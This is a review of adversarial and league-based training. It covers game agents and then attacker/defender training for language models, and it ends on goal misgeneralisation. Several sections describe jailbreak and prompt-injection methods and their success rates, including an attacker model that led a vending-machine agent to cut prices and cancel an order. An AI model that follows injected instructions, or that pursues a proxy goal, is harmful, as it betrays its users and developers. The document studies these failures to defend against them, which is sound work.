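Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used a simpler design to isolate the effect of having more opponents. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between two steps:

1. Freeze the protagonist and train every opponent against it.
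2. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.

Each opponent received as many training steps as the protagonist, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times as many steps as the protagonist alone received. Czempin and Gleave trained the protagonist for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. They usually trained five protagonists per setting and three adversaries against each.

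In laser tag, adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outperform an agent trained by self-play. The number generally rose when agents were trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, and at 80 it was almost double the self-play figure. The gains became smaller as the population grew.

Training against 80 opponents to get this protection took about 2 billion steps in total, while the attack still needed fewer than 30 million. The attacker's training therefore fell from about 60% of the defender's to 1.5%, even though the attack had become harder. A developer with spare computing power may still accept this, especially if attackers can play only a limited number of games against the agent. Czempin and Gleave point out that further self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged, whereas extra computation can be used to train against more opponents.

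The protection also didn't last, as adversaries that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average. The adversaries' average results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the attack. Czempin and Gleave suspect this happened because training against the self-play agents was less stable. The self-play agents also varied a lot, with some resisting every attack and others losing quickly.

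The second game, Simple Push, needed far fewer opponents. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Adversaries found no weakness in self-play agents in the original game because it was so simple, so Czempin and Gleave gave the players a channel for sending each other meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore these signals, but adversaries could exploit self-play agents when 50 signals were available. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. Adversaries then needed at least as many training steps as the protagonist to gain an advantage, and even with twice as many the advantage was small.

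Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how much information the players observe. Simple Push allows only a handful. If they are right, Go could need a very large population, because even attacks that all work by capturing rings of stones differ enough to beat earlier fixes.

### When a simple exploiter does better than a trained one

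Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, tested a league on a different problem, sharing a resource fairly. Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of the resource is available, and each agent either claims it or yields. If only one agent claims, it gets the whole unit. If several claim, they split a fraction 1 − c of the unit equally and the rest is lost. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

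Most of the agents are cooperators, which share one policy and train to keep their average income high and their incomes similar. An exploiter only wants as much as possible for itself. Savcı measures its success by

ρ = exploiter's share of everything handed out / fair share

With six agents, the fair share is one sixth. An exploiter that collects 40% of the total has a ρ of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A value of 1 is perfectly fair, and 6 means that the exploiter took everything.

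The league repeatedly trained the cooperators against a pool of past exploiters and added a new exploiter to the pool. The comparison group trained only against an adversary that always claimed. The first two rows below give the results against a freshly trained exploiter, and the last row gives the results for cooperators from a league against an exploiter that always claims.

| Fraction lost when agents compete (c) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
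|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training adversary, trained exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League, trained exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League, exploiter that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Against trained exploiters, the league was clearly better. But at c = 0.9, the trained exploiter took only 20% of what was handed out, while the one that always claimed took about 65%. The trained exploiter had learned to hold back until the last quarter of the game, because the cooperators responded to earlier claims by claiming too. The exploiter that always claimed ignored this response, and cooperators had little reason to keep competing with it because doing so gained them only 0.05 units each per step.

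The last two rows are not perfectly comparable, because the trained exploiter maximised the amount it received, while ρ measures its share. An exploiter that always claims causes more waste and may get a larger share of a smaller total. Still, anyone who tested the league only with trained exploiters would have concluded that it was safest at c = 0.9, where a one-line strategy did the most damage.

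At the two lower values of c, Savcı also tried training without a league, against either one exploiter that kept learning or four of them. Both did about as well as the league, so the advantage over the fixed adversary seems to come from facing opponents that adapt. The game, with six agents and two possible actions, is also far too small to show how a league would perform in something like StarCraft.

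### Opponents that are new but not hostile

Drone racing gives some evidence that training against varied opponents helps an agent deal with unfamiliar ones. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to race small quadrotors in simulation. Past versions of the policy made up 75% of its opponents, with more weight on recent ones. The rest came from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four had learned to fly as fast as possible without seeing other drones, and sixteen came from groups that had trained together.

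Unlike AlphaStar's league, this one had no exploiters. None of the 20 policies had trained to beat the learner, so it tests only the value of variety.

Geles and colleagues simulated 64,000 four-drone races between policies trained by five methods. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. Those trained by fictitious self-play completed about 80% of the race distance, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. The league-trained policy had the highest completion rate, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds.

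Geles and colleagues found that policies trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but were worse at avoiding new partners. When copies of one such policy raced each other, the completion rate dropped to about 60%. For copies of the league-trained policy, the rate was about 90% in races of four, the number used in training, and 56% in races of eight.

The policy also flew real drones against a five-time Swiss national champion, though it had never trained against people. In five one-on-one races, the policy finished every time, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average. The champion was usually behind and crashed while taking risks to catch up.

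These results show that the policy copes with unfamiliar racing styles and larger fields, but not how it would fare against a drone trained to make it crash. The simulated opponents were also trained in the same kinds of ways as the league, so they were new policies but not entirely new types of opponent.

Testing an agent against an equilibrium policy has a similar limitation. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained poker agents partly in a league, and the agents came close to breaking even against a Nash equilibrium policy in Leduc poker. This is a reasonable check of basic competence, but an equilibrium policy does not adapt to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock still breaks even on average against the equilibrium policy.

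### Opening an agent to the public

Public play tests an agent against people with many different ideas, some of whom will look for a trick that beats it. OpenAI Five won more than 99% of its games in an online arena in 2019, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly. Such teams barely affect the overall win rate. If one team in a thousand could win every time and all teams played equally often, the agent could still win 99.9% of its games.

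*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent with a similarly impressive public record that was trained without a league. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent learned by plain self-play for seven days on four GPUs, then came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first series is much stronger evidence of robustness than a ladder ranking alone, because one person had 256 games to look for a reliable way to win and still won only 26% of them.

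### Changing the learning rule instead of the opponents

Leagues deal with cycles by keeping old opponents in training. Another approach changes the learning rule so that self-play settles near an equilibrium instead of circling it. The best-known example is DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for Stratego. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and sees an opposing piece's type only when it fights one of their own. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained DeepNash with regularised Nash dynamics (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

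Regularisation means adding a penalty that keeps a policy close to some reference. Here each player has a reference policy, and the reward becomes

r′ = r − η · log(π(a) / π<sub>ref</sub>(a)) + η · log(σ(b) / σ<sub>ref</sub>(b))

where π is the player's policy and a its action, σ is the opponent's policy and b its action, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference does and gains when the opponent does so. Training repeats three steps:

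1. Modify the rewards with the current reference policies.
2. Let both players learn until their policies settle. In the theoretical version, the penalty guarantees that they do.
3. Use the resulting policies as the new references.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and η is 0.2. The player who wants the coins to match settles on 89.6% heads, and the other player settles on 26.3%. At this point, the first player could win 0.95 more per round by showing tails instead of heads, but the penalty for moving further from the reference exactly cancels this gain. Using these policies as the new references gives about 47% and 39% in the next iteration, then 48% and 50% in the one after that, close to the equilibrium of 50% for both.

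This convergence is proven for the exact procedure, but DeepNash approximates that procedure with a neural network. Perolat and colleagues describe the result as robust against opponents that try to exploit it, but they note that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. In their main test against people, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website.

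Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why little can be learned about exploitability from these games. The opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of programs. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed and that they could safely repeat anything that worked. Most top players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

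### Exact measurements in smaller games

Researchers can measure exploitability without training an exploiter if a game is small enough to compute an exact best response. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did this for five games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. These games have millions of decision situations, far more than Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in over 7,000 training runs.

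Three of the seven were policy gradient methods, which directly make actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy π that maximises

average value of π − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/s) · KL(π, π<sub>old</sub>)

KL measures how different two policies are. The first penalty keeps the policy close to a reference ρ, often one that picks every action with equal probability, so the policy stays random enough. The second keeps each update small, and s controls the update's size. PPO has its own versions of both, an "entropy bonus" that rewards randomness and a limit on updates.

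PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm all failed to outperform these simpler methods. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies underestimated PPO because they gave it too little regularisation. They did not test a league like AlphaStar's, so exploiters might still help. Given this result, a league should have to beat well-tuned, regularised self-play before anyone credits the league for its agents' robustness.

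FightLadder did not make that comparison. Its agents all trained with the entropy bonus set to zero, which may explain some of their exploitability. Both regularised self-play and a regularised league might have done better.

### DeepNash's successor

Sokota and colleagues used regularised self-play to train Ataraxos, a Stratego program, for less than $8,000. They estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. They started with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both over time. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but then lost its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit.

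Before each move, Ataraxos also runs a search that adjusts the move probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the trained network's choices. Removing this penalty lowered the program's Elo from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without any search. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks of the network it used to simulate the opponent, and these gains did not carry over to other opponents.

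The main test of Ataraxos gave Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, a real chance to find its weaknesses. He played 20 games over three weeks, with time to prepare between games. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer came closer. A version of the program without search won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. Niemeijer then played 50 more games against a version with search that arranged its pieces in the same way, so he could still use much of what he had learned. That version won 31, lost 14 and drew 5.

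These series are much better evidence than the Gravon games because the player had the time, knowledge and incentive to look for a weakness. But even though one person found none in 20 games, a trained exploiter still might.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The attackers in these tests differed greatly in strength. The adversary that beat KataGo planned its moves using KataGo's own network, whereas the exploiters in Street Fighter and laser tag learned only from playing against the frozen agent. The success of the latter, fairly simple attacks is strong evidence that those agents were exploitable.

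The victims differed just as much. KataGo was superhuman when it lost, while most of the Street Fighter agents were weaker than the game's built-in opponent. The similar win rates of their exploiters therefore don't show that leagues and self-play are equally vulnerable in general. To test that, researchers would have to train both kinds of agent to a similar strength in the same game and attack them with the same budget.

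Go also differs from Stratego, poker and fighting games because a player can avoid being exploited without ever randomising. Regularisation keeps a policy from becoming predictable, but the network still sees no large rings if neither side builds one. Success in Stratego is therefore only limited evidence that the same method would have prevented KataGo's blind spot.

FightLadder's experiments ran on one server with eight GPUs, far less hardware than AlphaStar had, so the league's own exploiters may have had too little time to catch up with the main agent. A larger league might have produced more robust agents, but this one already had the largest training budget of the methods compared.

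## Running attacker and defender curricula for language models

Companies that release language models also have to prepare them for people who look for weaknesses. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful content that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The attacker can put these instructions in a chat message (direct injection) or in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection).

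Developers usually collect such attacks from human testers and train the next model to resist them. Some now also train an attacker model, which serves as the exploiter. The attacker is rewarded when a defender model fails, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack while still doing its task.

### Differences from board games

An attacker can send a language model any text, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. Training can cover only a tiny part of what a defender might read, so blind spots are even harder to rule out than in Go.

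The outcome is also less certain than in Go, where the rules determine who has won. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, which most training systems leave to another neural network. Either player can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found automated judges unreliable for this reason and checked their successful attacks by hand.

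Finally, the defender can avoid producing anything harmful by refusing every request, but that would make it useless. Training therefore has to include harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam is close to ordinary self-play, because a single model plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, gave the model 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The model first rewrites a request as the attacker, to make it harder to handle correctly, and then answers the rewritten version as the defender. In both roles, it can reason privately before it writes.

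A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer was harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. If both amounts are 1, the scores are as follows.

| Request | Defender's response | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
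| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite score. If half the requests are benign, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that responds correctly averages 2. The attacker earns an extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign, so that the defender keeps seeing both.

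For a simplified, zero-sum version of this game, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt. Refusing always scores zero in that version, so the defender's equilibrium score must be at least zero. If any prompt gave the defender a score below its equilibrium score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which can't happen at an equilibrium. But the proof counts a response as safe whenever the judge scores it at zero or above, and nothing guarantees that training a large model reaches an equilibrium.

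The main experiment compared self-play with training only the defender against a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of test prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4o.

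| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | Benign requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus fine-tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus fine-tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

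Self-play made the model considerably safer than defender-only training did, but on their own both methods greatly reduced the quality of its ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues restored this quality by also fine-tuning the model on 30,000 answers that its original version had written. The fine-tuning reversed some of the safety gain, raising the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27% to 37%. On a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, the fine-tuned self-play model did no better than the fine-tuned defender-only model.

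The drawbacks also depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4% despite the fine-tuning, and the share of benign requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. Self-play's largest reduction in successful attacks, 95%, came on an easy test, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Attacks became more varied when the attacker trained against a defender that kept improving. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic made up no more than 30%. The self-play attacker's attacks were also less similar to one another in meaning on average, which Liu and colleagues report as a 17.8% gain in diversity.

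Liu and colleagues also tried three automated attack methods that adjust to the model's responses. After Self-RedTeam training, these attacks succeeded less often against every model tested, but one that plans over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. This improvement may have been small because Self-RedTeam trained on single messages.

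Self-RedTeam did less well in an evaluation by a competing project, AdvGame. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces AdvGame's figures for a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell only from 18.8% to 16.8%, and the share of benign requests the model answered in a test of excessive caution fell from 95.6% to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues report a slight rise on the second test. The two groups may have tested different versions of the method, but the size of its benefits is uncertain.

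### Giving the attacker a head start

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained separate attacker and defender models using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average μ:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If four attacks score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four score zero, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

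A weak attacker gives neither side much to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. Exploiters in small StarCraft leagues had a similar problem when they could not catch up with the main agent.

The solution was a curriculum in which the attacker trained first against a frozen model, GPT-4.1, and then against a defender that was also learning. Attacker and defender alternated, each training for ten updates at a time. Attackers meant for longer conversations had an extra stage in which they practised adapting to the target's replies over up to five turns.

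This preparation taught the attacker a skill it would otherwise have lacked. Models whose safety training had been removed were willing to attack, but the best of them succeeded on only about half of the test tasks over several turns, compared with about 90% for the trained attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded against the resulting defender, with the standard deviation across seeds.

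| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 |
| No head start for the attacker | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |
| Rewards combined before comparison | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
| Turns of one update instead of ten | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |

The third row concerns the use of several rewards, such as one for the attack's success and one for staying on the assigned task. The full method standardises each reward separately before summing them, so that a reward that varies little still has an effect. The head start and the separate rewards appear to help most, but the size of their benefit is unclear because there were only three runs each and the results varied widely. None of the changes noticeably affected general knowledge or the willingness to answer benign requests.

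Training against a stronger attacker also made the defender safer. When the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender answered fewer of WildJailbreak's benign requests, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

The main weakness was that the attacker settled on a few ways of presenting its requests as training continued, and the defender remained vulnerable to jailbreaks written differently. Two methods that keep a model's choice of words more random helped little, probably because an attacker can vary its words without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several defenders.

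### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

OpenAI used many defenders when it trained GPT-Red, an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop that works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result. Give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
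2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, study the responses and submit a final attack.
3. Check whether the attack is valid. If it is not, the attacker receives no reward.
4. Insert the valid attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the original task.
6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

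The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that no real outsider could. For example, an attacker who controls a web page cannot also change how the defender's search tool works. In most scenarios, GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Ordinary programs and language models together enforce these limits.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons its task, neither side succeeds, so the defender gains nothing by refusing everything. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and the theoretical guarantees for self-play in two-player zero-sum games do not apply directly.

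In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to search for each model's particular weaknesses. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. When they tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight, many failed, so the attacker had not just found one method that worked against all nine.

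This population resembles a league's opponent pool but serves a different purpose. AlphaStar's pool mainly prevented forgetting, and the varied attacks came from its nine exploiters. OpenAI instead trained one attacker and varied its targets. If GPT-Red misses a category of attack, the loop has no second exploiter, trained from a different starting point, that might find it.

In a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against frozen attackers. One group of defenders trained against a language model that was only prompted to attack. A second group faced the same kind of attacker, but one that could test its drafts first, and a third faced an attacker that learned during training. On held-out tests, the third group improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The attackers also showed little sign of cycling, since later versions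 did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender.

The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and was trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.5 without this training roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could test drafts on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead probably comes from repeated access. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

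After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. For one test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the half of the attacks that succeeded least often and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out several sets of tasks and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case. These tests still contained some scoring errors, so even a perfect defender might not have reached 100%.

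GPT-Red itself now rarely succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of its direct injections. The rate for indirect injections was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The article adds that these results come from OpenAI's own tests and that independent tests are still needed.

These are rates per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, divides the number of successful attacks by the number of times the attacker queried the defender. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, but an attacker who keeps trying clearly has a better chance of success than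 the rate per attempt.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with older models that differed in many other ways, and some of those models had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The company says that general capabilities did not decline and that the robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

The gains may be limited to the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against jailbreaks spread over several messages, though OpenAI was still revising that test and treated the result as provisional.

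GPT-Red had also finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. It could revise its drafts while attacking GPT-5.6, but it had not trained against that model. In Go, the original cyclic adversary also nearly always lost to the repaired KataGo until researchers trained the adversary further. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers in turn, and say that robustness "remains far from solved".

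### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that testing defences with old attacks can be misleading. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and adapted it to how the defence worked. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimisation and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

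Three of the 12 defences had trained a model on examples of attacks. The table compares them.

| Defence | Threat | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections | 96% |

MetaSecAlign had allowed only 2% of attacks in a test with a fixed set of prompts. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against fixed or weak attacks does not generalise. They cite earlier research on image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only if the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

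This supports training an attacker alongside the defender, and Wallace and colleagues, who include Nasr, cite the study as a reason for doing so. But Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, also failed, even though its detector had been trained to withstand adaptive attacks. The attackers could make the protected model perform a different task about as accurately as it would with no defence. Training against an attacker therefore does not help much if later attackers are stronger.

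Human attackers were still the most effective. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%. GPT-Red's later results suggest that trained attackers have since improved, though the two studies used different scenarios and targets.

The 12 defences did not include Self-RedTeam or any model trained with GPT-Red, so the study does not show that these would fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that fails under these conditions may still increase the computation an attack needs.

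### Tests of a later model

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, including those from attackers that OpenAI had held out of its training. This is some evidence that the robustness carries over to new attackers, but OpenAI built those attackers too.

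The same report includes a test by an outside company, Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with additional safeguards, so the model's training may not account for the whole improvement.

Astra's advantage over Sol was smaller in Gray Swan's test than in OpenAI's own. Its failure rate was about a third of Sol's in Gray Swan's test, but about one eighteenth of Sol's against GPT-Red's indirect injections in OpenAI's. The tests measure failure differently, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect such a gap if part of the improvement applied only to attacks like GPT-Red's.

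Gray Swan's attacks also came from competitions held before either model was released, so nobody had designed them to exploit Astra. A stricter test would train a new attacker against Astra itself, as researchers did with each repaired version of KataGo. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

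## What an exploiter can reveal about an agent's goals

An agent that loses to an exploiter may have pursued the right goal but misjudged the situation, or it may have judged the situation correctly but pursued a goal its developers didn't intend. Training against opponents has exposed many misjudgements. Whether it can also expose unintended goals depends mainly on what the opponent is rewarded for.

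### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but scores badly because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward. The agent's "goal" here means the reward that best explains its behaviour, regardless of how the network works inside.

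Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

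Its score alone would not have shown this, because an agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may only mean that it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

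Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The coin had always been next to this wall, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it got there. Its value network, which estimates future reward, gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. An exploiter that uses the agent's value estimates, like the one Bairamian and colleagues trained, could be misled about the policy's goal.

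### Failures of skill and failures of goal

Unlike an agent with a blind spot, which fails at what it is trying to do, the CoinRun agent succeeds at pursuing the wrong goal. The table compares the CoinRun agent with two earlier cases.

| Case | Result under the training reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo loses a ring of stones | Bad | Skill: KataGo rates the ring as safe |
| A seeker rides a box into the hiders' fort | Good | Design: the simulator allows a move that nobody intended |
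| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Bad | Goal: the agent heads for the end of the level |

KataGo's losses look like failures of skill because more search often corrected them. If KataGo had been pursuing a goal other than winning, more search should have helped it achieve that goal instead. In box surfing, the seekers scored well on the reward they had trained on, so this is not goal misgeneralisation either. Langosco and colleagues treat such unwanted behaviour as a separate problem, a badly specified reward.

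Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for telling a failure of skill from a failure of goal. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by models in which the agent pursues a goal and by models in which it follows fixed rules without one. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths that led to the goal's old location, and 7% for paths that wandered at random after the starting point was changed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and they note that games with several agents do not fit the framework naturally.

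Some cases are hard to classify even informally. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The researchers describe this as a goal of collecting keys, but one could also call it a bad plan for opening chests.

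The distinction matters because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

### Why opponents might correct a wrong goal

The argument for opponent curricula as a safeguard against wrong goals has three premises:

1. Opponents create situations that would otherwise be rare or absent in training.
2. Some of these situations separate the intended goal from a proxy, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour.
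3. Training on these situations replaces the proxy with the intended goal.

Hide-and-seek and the attacks on KataGo support the first premise well, but an opponent can only change what it controls. Suppose a developer adds an opponent to CoinRun that moves the enemies and earns a point whenever the agent misses the coin. Agent A heads for the coin, agent B heads for the right-hand end of the level, and both dodge equally well. The percentages in this example are invented.

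| Opponent | A gets the coin | B gets the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies wait where the agent has to jump | 80% | 80% |
| Enemies chase the agent | 60% | 60% |
| Best response using only the enemies | 50% | 50% |
| Opponent that can also move the coin | 50% | 5% |

As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, A and B take the same route and meet the same enemies, so they are equally exploitable by any opponent that controls only the enemies. Training against such opponents may make B better at dodging, but B gains nothing by pursuing the coin instead. An opponent that can move the coin immediately reveals that A seeks the coin while B seeks the right-hand end.

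The second premise has another problem. An exploiter is rewarded only when the agent loses, so it isn't rewarded for finding situations in which the agent wins in an unintended way. Suppose A and B now both head for the coin, wherever it is. The levels also contain harmless animals that the developer wants left alone, but the reward doesn't depend on them. A steps around the animals and B tramples them, and neither route is slower or riskier. Even an opponent that controls the whole level does equally well against both, because trampling never stops B from reaching the coin.

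This gap may not arise in Go, where the developer usually wants only to win. A wrong goal that mattered would make a Go program lose from some positions, and an exploiter could in principle find those positions. A developer who also cares how the agent wins can't rely on the exploiter to check its methods.

### How many unusual situations are enough

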